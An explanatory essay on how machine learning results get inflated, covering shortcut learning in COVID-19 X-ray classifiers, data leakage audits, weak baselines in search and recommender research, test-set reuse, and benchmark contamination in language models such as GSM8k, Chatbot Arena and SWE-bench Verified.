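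They had hoped that data from a single region would solve the problem. But networks trained on the Valencia data, where the X-rays with and without COVID-19 still came from separate collections, also did well on Valencia X-rays and badly on X-rays from elsewhere. They warned that even a good score at a new hospital may not be enough. A network can detect a patient's sex and the angle of the X-ray at any hospital, and if either is related to who has COVID-19, the network can use it as a shortcut there too. They concluded that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of the disease. The loss of half the performance supports this fairly well, but nobody knows how much of the remaining half came from real signs and how much from shortcuts.

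### None fit for use

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed the whole literature from January to October 2020. Their search returned 2,212 papers, of which 415 seemed relevant. They dropped most of those because the papers did not describe their methods well enough to be repeated, and examined the rest in detail. In the 2021 published version, which covers 62 studies, they found that none of the models had potential clinical use.

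The preprint gives the details for 61 of these studies. Forty-seven tested their model only on data from the same source as the training data. Thirteen reported a test on outside data, but one of those had unknowingly used images from its own training set.

Sixteen papers took their examples of ordinary pneumonia from a well-known public dataset of children aged one to five, commonly without mentioning the children's ages. The COVID-19 patients were adults, so a model trained on this mixture can score very well by telling adults from small children.

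Other mistakes came from what Roberts and colleagues call Frankenstein datasets, which are assembled from existing datasets and released under a new name. The makers of one combined three collections without realising that one of the three already contained another. Anyone who trained a model on one Frankenstein dataset and tested it on another could be using the same X-rays for both, while believing that they came from different hospitals.

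Roberts and colleagues concluded that none of the models was usable partly because their standards were strict. They judged each paper by what it reported, so a good model with a poor description failed, and they excluded several papers from leading journals for this reason. But 54 of the 61 best-documented papers still had a high risk of bias in at least one respect.

### Why a two-year-old warning did not help

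Roberts and colleagues blame the urgency of the pandemic for many of the studies that used obviously biased data. That is surely part of the reason. In the spring of 2020 there were few public images of COVID-19, and research groups often could not test their models on patients from a second hospital, as Zech and colleagues had asked, because they could not get the data.

But some useful checks needed no new patients. Roberts and colleagues describe how Gianluca Maguolo and another researcher covered the lungs in X-rays and trained a network on the rest of each image. The network could still identify which collection an X-ray came from, with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.9997. This is a blind baseline like the ones for questions about photographs, and any group with a working model could have run it in an afternoon. Reporting the patients' ages takes even less time, and would have shown that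 some of them were children. Of the 37 deep learning papers in the detailed review, 26 did not report the demographics of their training and test groups.

Many of the people building the models may also never have seen the warning. Zech and colleagues published in a medical journal, and by then the tools for training an image classifier were free and easy to use for anyone with a computer science background. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, from 2023, offers some indirect evidence. It tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for clues such as sharpness and contrast, and found them only in COVIDx, which computer scientists had put together. Medical professionals had curated the other three. Four collections are a small sample, and involving doctors doesn't prevent shortcuts in general, since Zech and colleagues' data came straight from hospitals. Still,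 Roberts and colleagues recommend that journals choose reviewers from both professions, and their own team included both.

Public datasets made the problem worse by obscuring where the images came from. The children's dataset circulated under a second name after somebody reposted it on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. A researcher who downloaded it there could train a model without reading the paper that described the patients. Biologists who worked on HeLa cells labeled with another name could at least test the cells.

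### Leakage in other sciences

Dupuy and Simon had audited one field, while Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected such audits from every discipline where they could find them. The 22 audits they found, from 17 fields, together identified leakage in 294 papers. Researchers in each field had discovered the problem independently and often had their own name for it, which made the audits hard to search for.

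They sorted the errors into eight types.

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Scoring a model on the data that trained it |
| Preparing training and test data together | Filling in missing values using the whole dataset |
| Choosing predictors on all the data | The gene studies that Ambroise and McLachlan criticised |
| Duplicates | The same X-ray in the training set and the test set |
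| Predictors that give away the answer | Predicting high blood pressure from the use of blood pressure drugs |
| Test data older than training data | Forecasting an event with a model that has learned from later years |
| Related examples on both sides of the split | Tissue images from one patient in both sets |
| An unrepresentative test set | Leaving out borderline cases when testing a model that diagnoses autism |

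The last type goes beyond the usual meaning of "leakage". Kapoor and Narayanan include Zech and colleagues' result in it, although no information had passed from the test set to the network and most researchers would call the problem a shortcut. They defend this choice by arguing that the cause is the same, a false connection between clue and outcome, and so is the effect, a score that is too high. But it means that the 294 papers include both simple mistakes that a careful student would avoid and problems that nobody yet knows how to solve in general.

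Kapoor and Narayanan present the number as a lower limit, because most audits read only the text of papers and not the code. But they searched for audits that had found errors, so the number doesn't measure how common leakage is in science as a whole.

Kapoor and Narayanan's in-depth study of civil war prediction is more informative. Political scientists had reported that modern machine learning could predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old method. Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 possibly relevant papers, of which 12 predicted civil war, tested the prediction on separate data, and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 had leakage, and these were the same four that claimed a large advantage for complex models. All four had appeared in leading journals.

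In one of the four, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. Two others incorrectly reused a dataset whose missing values had already been filled in. The fourth used predictors that were proxies for the outcome. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models' advantage disappeared in three cases and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 AUC in the other. Leakage had also raised the old method's scores, but the complex models gained more from it.

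Readers should worry more about which four of the 12 papers had leakage than about the number. Leakage produces surprisingly good results, which journals like to publish, so a field's most impressive findings will contain more than their fair share of errors. Nine of the 12 papers, even some without leakage, gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. One reported an AUC of 0.85 on a test set with 11 outbreaks of civil war, and Kapoor and Narayanan calculated that the true value could lie anywhere from 0.66 to 0.95.

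A later essay, *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, raised the count to about 650 papers in 30 fields. The count depends on how many people have looked for leakage, so the increase doesn't show that leakage had become more common. Most of the 30 fields are medical, and the essay suggests that this is because medical researchers review their field's work more carefully.

The essay also suggests why the errors last. Researchers who expect too much of machine learning assume they have made a mistake when a model does badly, and keep adjusting it. When it does well, they stop checking. Some researchers had written to complain that they could not publish sound work because their properly tested models did not beat the inflated scores already in print. These complaints are anecdotal, but they are consistent with Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, in which careful labs lose out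 to labs that publish more. Later papers also rarely mention corrections. The essay cites a finding that, after a study has failed to replicate, only 3% of the articles citing it mention the failed replication.

### Checklists and regulators

The usual response in medicine has been a checklist. TRIPOD, a guideline for reporting studies of medical prediction models, was published in 2015. TRIPOD+AI replaced it in 2024, with 27 items that explicitly cover machine learning. Kapoor and Narayanan proposed a form with 21 questions, on which researchers must argue that their training and test data are separate, that each predictor is legitimate, and that the test set represents the population they make claims about. They later helped write REFORMS, a 32-item checklist for any science that uses machine learning.

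A reporting guideline can make leakage easier to see, but it doesn't prevent it, and authors can ignore the guideline. TRIPOD was five years old when the COVID-19 papers appeared. Roberts and colleagues checked the deep learning papers against eight items they considered essential from another checklist, and 215 of 254 failed. The most common failing was not explaining how the authors had chosen their final model. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that nobody can verify the answers on their own form unless the authors share their code and data.

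Regulators have more power than journals, since a company can't sell a medical device without their approval. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts issued ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that developers should keep training and test data independent, with the patient, the method of acquiring the data and the site listed as possible links between the two. The principles are only advice, but the FDA can reject an application. A model that outputs a probability needs a threshold above which it reports disease, and most of the papers Roberts and colleagues reviewed did not state how they had set theirs. According to Roberts and colleagues, the FDA is stricter than journals on this point and would reject an application with that omission.

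Research practice seems to have changed less. In 2024, six years after Zech and colleagues' study and three years after Roberts and colleagues published their review, *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* still said that chest X-ray models are typically tested on patients from the same source as the training data, and that researchers often overlook whether a model works elsewhere. These are general remarks in the paper's introduction rather than a count of studies.

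Some groups now try to remove the clues before training begins. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, from 2025, names shortcut learning as a major reason why the COVID-19 models failed, and presents AutoQC, a free program that checks large collections of X-rays and picks out images for a person to review. Reviewing only those images takes much less work than inspecting every one, which someone at Mount Sinai would have had to do to notice the reversed colours. AutoQC can't replace a test at another hospital, because a program can only look for the kinds of clue its designers thought of, and Zech and colleagues' network could recognise NIH images from most parts of the picture.

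## Search and recommendation: new methods compared with weak old ones

In the civil war papers that Kapoor and Narayanan examined, leakage made complex models look better than logistic regression. A new method can also look better because the older method it is compared with performs badly, even if nothing is wrong with the test set.

This problem has a long record in information retrieval, the branch of computer science that studies search. Researchers usually show that a new method works by comparing it with a baseline, an older or simpler method run on the same test. They choose the baseline themselves and normally adjust its settings too.

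### Five improvements without progress

Suppose the best system in a 1999 competition scored 0.30 on a search test, and five later papers used the same test.

| Paper | Baseline | New method | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 14% |
| 2003 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 13% |
| 2005 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 14% |
| 2007 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 13% |
| 2009 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 14% |

The 2009 method scores the same as the 2001 method, and all five methods do worse than the 1999 system. Yet every paper reports a gain, and all of these gains may be real and statistically significant. A reader who multiplied them together would wrongly conclude that search had improved by 88%.

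Combining the five methods might not help much either. If all of them work by adding related words to the query, a system that already has one will gain little from the others. Researchers call improvements additive if each still helps a system that includes the rest. The only way to find out whether a new method's improvement is additive is to test the method on top of a strong baseline.

### A decade of search results

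Since 1992 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run TREC, an annual evaluation in which research groups search the same documents with the same queries and assessors judge the results. The material stays available, so researchers can compare a new method with the original entries years later.

Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, checked whether scores on these collections had risen. They surveyed papers from SIGIR, the main conference on search, for 1998 to 2008, and from another conference, CIKM, for 2004 to 2008. For each experiment on a TREC collection, they recorded the scores of the baseline and the new method. A workshop paper from the same year, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, gives the details. The survey covered 108 papers, which had used 83 variants of 11 basic collections, so few results were directly comparable.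 The usual measure was average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and was averaged over queries.

On ad hoc search, the standard task of answering new queries from a fixed set of documents, Armstrong and colleagues found no upward trend in scores. Baselines were often worse than the median TREC entry. Only a few experiments beat the best entry, although the original entrants had worked without hindsight. Terrier, a free search program released in 2005, scored 0.248 on one collection, better than all but four of the results published on it since. Scores did rise on a different task, finding the key web pages on a topic, so the survey could detect progress where there was some.

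Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, showed that readers of the survey's graphs had gone too far in concluding that search had not improved in a decade. TREC queries come in short and long versions. The best TREC entries had typically used the long ones, which give a system more information, while many of the later papers had used the short ones. When Kharazmi and colleagues compared short-query results only with other short-query results, they found that researchers had beaten the best TREC score more than once on every collection, and that most published results had beaten it on two collections.

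The complaint about baselines was better supported. Kharazmi and colleagues applied ten newer techniques to a total of 101 TREC entries. The techniques often improved the weak entries significantly, but almost never improved the strong ones and often made them worse.

### What became of the public register

Armstrong and colleagues also built a remedy, a website described in *EvaluatIR* (2009). Researchers could upload a system's ranked results and receive a permanent link to its scores and a statistical comparison with other systems. Authors could find the strongest baseline there, and reviewers could check whether a paper had used it. Armstrong and colleagues foresaw that papers making the comparison openly would risk rejection, because few new methods seemed competitive with established systems.

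According to Lin (2018), in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, the EvaluatIR register "never gained traction", and several similar efforts also failed. Bassani (2023), in *Towards a Repository for Information Retrieval Runs*, proposed a website with the same purpose, sharing ranked results, but knew of no other such initiative and did not cite EvaluatIR.

A register of results can also fail because its benchmark becomes popular. The makers of BEIR, a collection of search benchmarks, kept its scores in a public spreadsheet that only they could edit. According to *Resources for Brewing BEIR* (2023), they could not keep the spreadsheet up to date once the benchmark became popular, and researchers started reporting results in different ways. An official leaderboard has since replaced the spreadsheet, and researchers submit their own results to it. *The Information Retrieval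 Experiment Platform* (2023) describes another attempt at a register, whose designers included popular collections and standard methods from the start so that the first users would have something to compare with.

The paper had over 130 citations by October 2018, and Kharazmi and colleagues credit it with encouraging workshops and conference sessions on reproducible research. But they looked through the 76 papers that had cited it by mid-2015 and found that none had repeated the survey.

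### The "neural hype"

By 2018 many search researchers had turned to neural networks. Jimmy Lin, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, doubted that networks trained only on public data, without the search and click records that companies hold, were better than older methods.

Lin's main baseline was BM25, a formula from 1994 that scores a document d for a query by adding up, over every query word t that the document contains,

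log[(N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)] × f(k₁ + 1) / [f + k₁(1 − b + b·l/L)].

N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word, so rare words count for more. The word appears f times in d, l is the length of d, and L is the average document length. The researcher sets k₁, which controls how much repeated words add, and b, which controls how far the formula corrects for length. Lin tried 760 combinations of k₁ and b. He also added RM3, a method that searches once, takes characteristic words from the top results, and searches again with those words added to the query.

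Lin compared this baseline with results from two unnamed neural papers, published in the previous two months, on Robust04, a collection of news articles from TREC 2004. The first paper reported an improvement from 0.2865 to 0.2971, but tuned BM25 with RM3 scored 0.2973. The paper's baseline was only about 0.011 too low, but that gap was at least as large as the claimed improvement. The second paper's best neural method scored 0.272, while Lin's baseline scored at least 0.2956 on the same splits of the data.

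Lin acknowledged that two papers chosen by a critic prove little about a field. The second paper had also used Robust04 mainly for context, with its primary experiments on another collection. So Yang, Lu and colleagues, including Lin, repeated the survey last done in 2009. For *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019), they searched eleven journals and conferences for every paper from 2005 to 2018 with results on Robust04, and got usable scores from 109 of them.

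In a third of the papers, the baseline was worse than the median TREC entry for short queries. In 60%, the paper's best result was worse than RM3 with its default settings. Only six papers beat the best entry from 2004, and the highest score, 0.3686, was from 2009. Scores showed no clear rise over more than a decade. Some papers were about speed or new frameworks and did not aim for a high score, but that hardly explains the lack of a clear rise.

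Yang and colleagues then used five neural models to reorder the results of Lin's baseline. One raised the score significantly, from 0.3033 to 0.3152, and the other four made almost no difference. All five implementations came from one software package, whose quality could have affected the result. The survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), by Lin, Rodrigo Nogueira and Andrew Yates, reports that Yates and others later found the same with completely different implementations and more models.

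### Pretrained language models

Lin's article appeared in December 2018. On 7 January 2019 Nogueira and Kyunghyun Cho submitted BERT, the language model that later failed McCoy and colleagues' test, to the leaderboard of MS MARCO, a search benchmark built from real questions to Microsoft's Bing. A system scores 1 on a question if it ranks a relevant passage first, 1/2 if its highest-ranked relevant passage is second, and so on, and 0 if none is in the top ten. BERT averaged 0.359, compared with 0.281 for the best system five days earlier, and at least two other teams confirmed its effectiveness within weeks.

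The earlier networks had to learn about relevance mostly from search data. BERT had already learned a great deal about language from ordinary text, so it needed far fewer search results judged for relevance. A year after his first article, Lin recanted in *The neural hype, justified!*, written for the December 2019 issue of the same newsletter and published online in 2021.

The gains also held up in the comparisons that the critics had wanted. In 2019 TREC held its first blind evaluation of leading neural and traditional search methods with a large training set. According to *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (2020), the organisers encouraged some groups to enter strong traditional baselines as well. Pretrained language models generally did best, followed by other neural networks and then the traditional methods. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) reports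 that the best pretrained system beat the best traditional one at ranking passages by 38% in 2019, 42% in 2020 and 36% in 2021. The lead was 125% in 2022, though the organisers suspect that harder queries contributed and warn against comparing years.

Language models also raised scores on Robust04. *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model* (2020) reports 0.384 for a larger language model, which reordered the results of BM25 with RM3. This improved on a strong baseline and beat the 0.3686 from 2009.

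Lin, and Yang and colleagues, were right about the papers they criticised. But a paper that uses a weak baseline has only failed to show that its method is better, and the method may still be good. Anyone who gave up on neural search after reading Lin in December 2018 would have done so a few weeks before it began to outperform older methods. Lin had not recommended giving up. He accepted that neural methods could be worth exploring before they outperformed older ones, but objected to researchers claiming that they already did.

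### Recommending what is popular

Recommender systems suggest films, products or articles based on what people have chosen before. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) tested whether the criticism of search research also applied to recommender systems. They found 18 papers from four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018 that proposed deep learning methods for recommending a short list of items. They asked the authors for any missing code or data and waited 30 days. They could reproduce 7 of the 18.

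"Are We Really Making Much Progress?" (2019) compared seven neural recommendation methods with simple ones, such as recommending what people with similar histories had chosen, and tried 35 settings for each simple method on each dataset. The neural methods ran with the settings originally reported as best for the same data, so the extra tuning did not give the simple methods an unfair advantage. Six of the seven neural methods failed to beat the simple ones consistently.

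One of the six was a memory network, tested on data from the review site Epinions. The researchers hid one item from each person's history and checked whether it appeared among the top five recommendations. The network succeeded for 42% of people, while recommending the site's most popular items to everyone succeeded for 54%. The original paper had not included that comparison. The other simple methods did worse than the network, succeeding for 35 to 38% of people.

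Another method, SpectralCF, had done well on a test set that its authors shared. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that popular items were far more dominant in this set than they would be in a random split. They asked the authors about it and got no explanation. With new random splits, SpectralCF found 18% of the relevant items in its top 20, about the same as recommending the most popular items. The similar-histories method found 29%.

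The seventh method, Mult-VAE, beat the simple baselines by 10 to 20%. Its advantage over SLIM, a linear method from 2011, was much smaller and depended on the measure.

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues called the result "phantom progress". They noticed that it sustains itself, because later papers use published neural methods as baselines, and beating a baseline shows very little if it was never better than the simple methods. The 11 papers they could not reproduce may have been better or worse than the rest. In a longer study with Simone Boglio, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), they raised the number of reproducible methods to 12. Simple methods could outperform 11 of these, and none of the 12 was consistently better than older learning methods.

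### Baselines in 2025 and 2026

The main conference on recommender systems acted within a year, opening a section for reproducibility papers in 2020. Said and Bellogín (2026) reviewed the section in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*. The section published 2 papers in its first year and 22 in 2025, although part of the growth came from admitting new kinds of paper, such as datasets and surveys. They credit the section with better documentation and more shared material, but find that even its papers mostly use the same few datasets and ways of testing as the rest of the field.

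Newer methods have raised the same doubts. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) examined systems that try to infer what a user currently wants. None of the papers it covered shared code for their baselines, so nobody could check how carefully the authors had tuned those baselines. The study calls its findings "sobering" and suggests that the latest models may have brought little progress, though it acknowledges that reproducibility in the field has improved over the past decade.

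*Keeping the Index Open* (2026) shows how much tuning a baseline can matter. Its new model scored 0.374 on a measure of how many relevant items appear in the top 20. SASRec, an older neural method, scored about 0.35 with its published settings and 0.389 after tuning. The new model would have comfortably beaten SASRec with the published settings. The paper reports the tuned scores and describes its model as slightly less accurate than the best baselines, but with other advantages.

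In search, some papers still omit details that readers need to judge a baseline. *When Do Anchor-Based Pointwise LLM Rerankers Help?* (2026), which repeats an earlier study of language models that reorder search results, notes that the original did not state its values of k₁ and b. Lin's group still supplies ready-made baselines, and *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (Sharifymoghaddam, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes the most recent ones, for the BRIGHT benchmark.

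BM25 is still worth including in comparisons. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) tested it on 1,656 queries about research on a slime mould, using the same kind of score as MS MARCO. BM25 scored 0.593. Two of six newer systems did clearly better, with the best scoring 0.707, and one was about level. The other three, including one that used a large language model to reorder BM25's results, did worse than BM25 alone.

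## Reused and leaked test sets, from ImageNet to language models

A benchmark is most useful when everyone uses the same test set for years, because scores from different papers are then comparable. But the scores are reliable only if the models are independent of the test examples. A researcher who tries fifty versions of a model and publishes the one with the best test score breaks that condition, even without training on any test examples. A field also breaks it by repeatedly building on whatever did best on the previous year's leaderboard.

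This kind of reuse inflated scores less than researchers had long assumed on the image benchmarks they had most in mind. A related problem, test questions getting into the training data, has done more damage to the testing of language models.

### Guessing one's way up a leaderboard

If an entrant in a competition answers 4,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, the entry will score about 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/4,000), or 0.8 percentage points. The best of 1,000 such entries will score about 52.6%, although it will do no better than the others on new questions.

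*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a much faster way to cheat. The entrant keeps every random entry that scored above 50% and answers each question by a majority vote among them. The kept entries are right only 50.6% of the time on average, but the vote combines their small advantages.

| Random entries | Best single entry | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61% |
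| 10,000 | 53.0% | 81% |

With k entries and n questions, the gain from picking the best entry grows roughly as √(log k / n), and the gain from voting grows roughly as √(k / n). Blum and Hardt simulated the voting attack on a leaderboard like those of Kaggle, the competition website, using 4,000 of 12,000 answers for the public ranking. The leaderboard showed a large improvement, but the final entry still did no better than chance on the other 8,000 answers.

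Their remedy, the Ladder algorithm, reveals a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. An entrant therefore learns almost nothing from a failed attempt, and each success makes another lucky one less likely. The worst possible error grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder can allow severe overfitting when the test set is small.

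Entrants in real competitions have tried to exploit the leaderboard. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle competition on the Higgs boson with nearly 2,000 participants. Lubos Motl's team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. It led the public ranking but came eighth in the final one, which Kaggle bases on a private part of the test set.

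But when Blum and Hardt tried the Ladder on 1,785 real entries from a Kaggle competition about photographs, it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own method. There had been little overfitting to prevent. They suggested this was because researchers who use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are more or less running the Ladder by hand.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

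In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested the warning on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. Researchers had used both benchmarks intensively for almost a decade. They built a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took pictures from the same website, Flickr, and from about the same years, and gave the people who checked the labels nearly the same instructions. Then they ran published models on the new test sets.

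Every model's accuracy fell, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the loss equaled about five years of progress. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the better models generally lost less, so the drop alone did not show that the field's progress was not real.

| Model | Accuracy on the original test | Accuracy on the new test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
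| CIFAR-10, an early neural network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10, the best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, an early neural network | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, the best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Each extra point of accuracy on the old test sets came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. If reuse had inflated the scores, later models should have gained less on the new tests than on the old ones, because they came out of more years of tuning on the same pictures and some of their gains would have been fitted to quirks of those pictures.

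Measuring the drop in percentage points slightly favors the later models, since a model near 100% has few points to lose. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the early network's doubled. But a harder test would have the same effect. Recht and colleagues sketch a model in which each picture has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the normal curve converts the difference between them into the chance of a correct answer. If the new pictures are simply harder, accuracies converted back through this curve should all fall by a similar amount. Both CIFAR-10 models in the table fall by about 0.45.

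Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the lower scores on their new ImageNet test to its pictures. To show how much the choice of pictures matters, they made three correctly labelled versions of the test from the same pool, varying only how many of the human checkers had to agree that a picture showed the object. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original in the version closest to ImageNet's own level of agreement, and 2.1 points above it in the version with the most agreement, so small decisions about which pictures to include can move scores by about 14 points. Recht and colleagues left open what made the closest version harder than the original.

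They also could not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount. Checking for that requires a second test set drawn at random from the same pool as the first, and neither benchmark had one.

### 120 competitions

Kaggle had been making such test sets for years. It usually splits a competition's test set at random, shows entrants their scores on the public part during the competition, and scores them on the private part once, at the end. Because the split is random, neither part is harder except by chance, so any systematic gap between the two scores must come from entrants adapting to the public part.

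In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 competitions. They looked most closely at the 34 scored by simple accuracy. In most of these, public and private accuracy differed by less than two percentage points on average, and either was about as likely to be higher. Among the top 10% of entries in the four competitions with the most entries, one of which had received 35,000, the largest differences were about one point.

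Five competitions had larger gaps, and all five had problems with their test data. One had a public test set of 90 examples, another had data from only seven people, and a third had a split that was not properly random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of 10,000 test examples. They also doubt that limiting the reuse of test sets makes machine learning more reliable.

The data don't fully support that last doubt. Blum and Hardt had noted in 2015 that Kaggle restricted how often entrants could resubmit, so reuse was already limited in these competitions. The ImageNet result is better evidence, since most researchers developed and tested their models on the same pictures that Recht and colleagues were replacing. Together, the two studies are strong evidence that ordinary reuse of a large test set does little harm. People trying to build a good classifier don't behave like the coin-tossing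 entrant, and their models are too similar to offer many chances for a lucky fit.

Warnings about overfitting from test reuse continued despite evidence against them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 survey that still listed this overfitting among the common failures of benchmarks, along with contaminated data and weak baselines.

### The bug in GPT-3's filter

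In 2015, image classifiers were normally not trained on the labeled pictures used to test them. Large language models, however, are trained on text collected across the web, where people post benchmarks and their answers. When those questions or answers end up in the training data, this form of leakage is called contamination.

OpenAI raised the problem itself in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3 and remarked that developers commonly trained large models without looking for contamination. OpenAI had tried to remove all overlaps with its benchmarks from the training data, but a bug left some in place, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

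So the researchers estimated afterwards how much the leaked examples had affected GPT-3's scores. They flagged every test example that shared a run of about 13 words with the training data, scored GPT-3 on the rest, and compared that score with its score on the whole benchmark. They flagged more than half of the examples in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores hardly changed.

The overlap count proved a poor guide when GPT-3's developers looked at individual cases. In three reading tests, they flagged over 90% of examples as overlapping with the training data, yet wherever they checked, the training data contained only the passage and not the questions and answers. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, GPT-3 scored three points lower on the clean (unflagged) examples. A model 25 times smaller, which could memorise far less, had a similar drop, so the clean examples may have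 been harder. For the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to, the developers found 132 of the test's items in the training data. They marked the PIQA and Winograd results with an asterisk, and left out several benchmarks that were almost entirely in the training data.

This was unusually frank. The paper also acknowledges that its method can miss the benefit of memorisation if the clean examples happen to be easier than the flagged ones. It describes this as unlikely because so many of the changes were close to zero.

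Outside researchers could not repeat the check without the training data, so they looked for indirect signs. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) measured how predictable benchmark passages were to GPT-3 and three versions of Meta's LLaMA. It compared the results with those for old Wikipedia text, which the models had probably seen, and for text too recent for them to have seen. All four models had apparently memorised material from three reading benchmarks. As with GPT-3's reading tests, the evidence covered only the passages, not the answers. *Task Contamination* (2023) examined whether models that seem to learn a task from a few examples had already seen it in training. On one inference test, scores ranged from 50.5% for an early GPT-3 model, slightly worse than always giving the most common answer, to 84.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The scores alone can't show whether such a rise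 came from a better model or from training on the task.

### Rewriting an arithmetic test

The most direct check on language models was to build a new test set, as Recht and colleagues had done for image classifiers. OpenAI released GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems, in 2021, and by 2024 the best models scored over 95% on it. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues created GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, written by people without help from any language model.

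The comparison was fair only if the new problems were no harder than the old ones from GSM8k, so the researchers tested the match in several ways. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

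The worst models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k. Several families, including Microsoft's Phi and most of the models from the French company Mistral, did worse on the new problems at nearly every size. The leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did about as well as before. In the ImageNet case every model lost accuracy, which suggested that the new pictures were harder, but on GSM1k some models did worse while others of similar ability did not. That difference is hard to explain except by what the models had trained on.

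Memorisation accounts for part of the drop. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops, but the squared rank correlation was 0.36, so most of the variation has other causes. For instance, developers may have trained on problems that resembled the benchmark, or picked whichever version of a model scored best on it.

The leading models may have shown no drop because their developers filtered the data better, or because a model that can really do arithmetic gains nothing from having seen the answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, since Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even the affected models could do a good deal of arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so it was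 also wrong to dismiss high GSM8k scores as pure memorisation.

### Choosing the best of 27

Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023, seemed to avoid contamination because it has no fixed questions. Visitors type whatever they like, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into scores. By 2025 it was probably the most watched ranking of language models.

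Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the leaderboard's organisers let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. As in the coin-tossing problem, if each version's measured score is its true score plus some luck, the highest measured score will on average be higher than that version's true score.

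To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points. If that is the usual 95% interval, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high by luck alone. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. Part of this gap may be real, since voters may prefer one version, so the gain from picking the highest-scoring version is not necessarily all luck. The paper's simulations give inconsistent gains for larger numbers of versions, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another.

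Frequent testing also gives companies more of the visitors' questions to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in one model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. They asked the organisers to forbid companies from withdrawing scores and to limit how many private versions each could test, for example to three. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard and had complained about its treatment there, but anyone can check mathematically that choosing the best of several scores inflates the result.

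### SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench, a model receives a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version with 500 problems that software engineers had vetted. Announcements of new models soon routinely included scores on it.

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had serious faults, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so if no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

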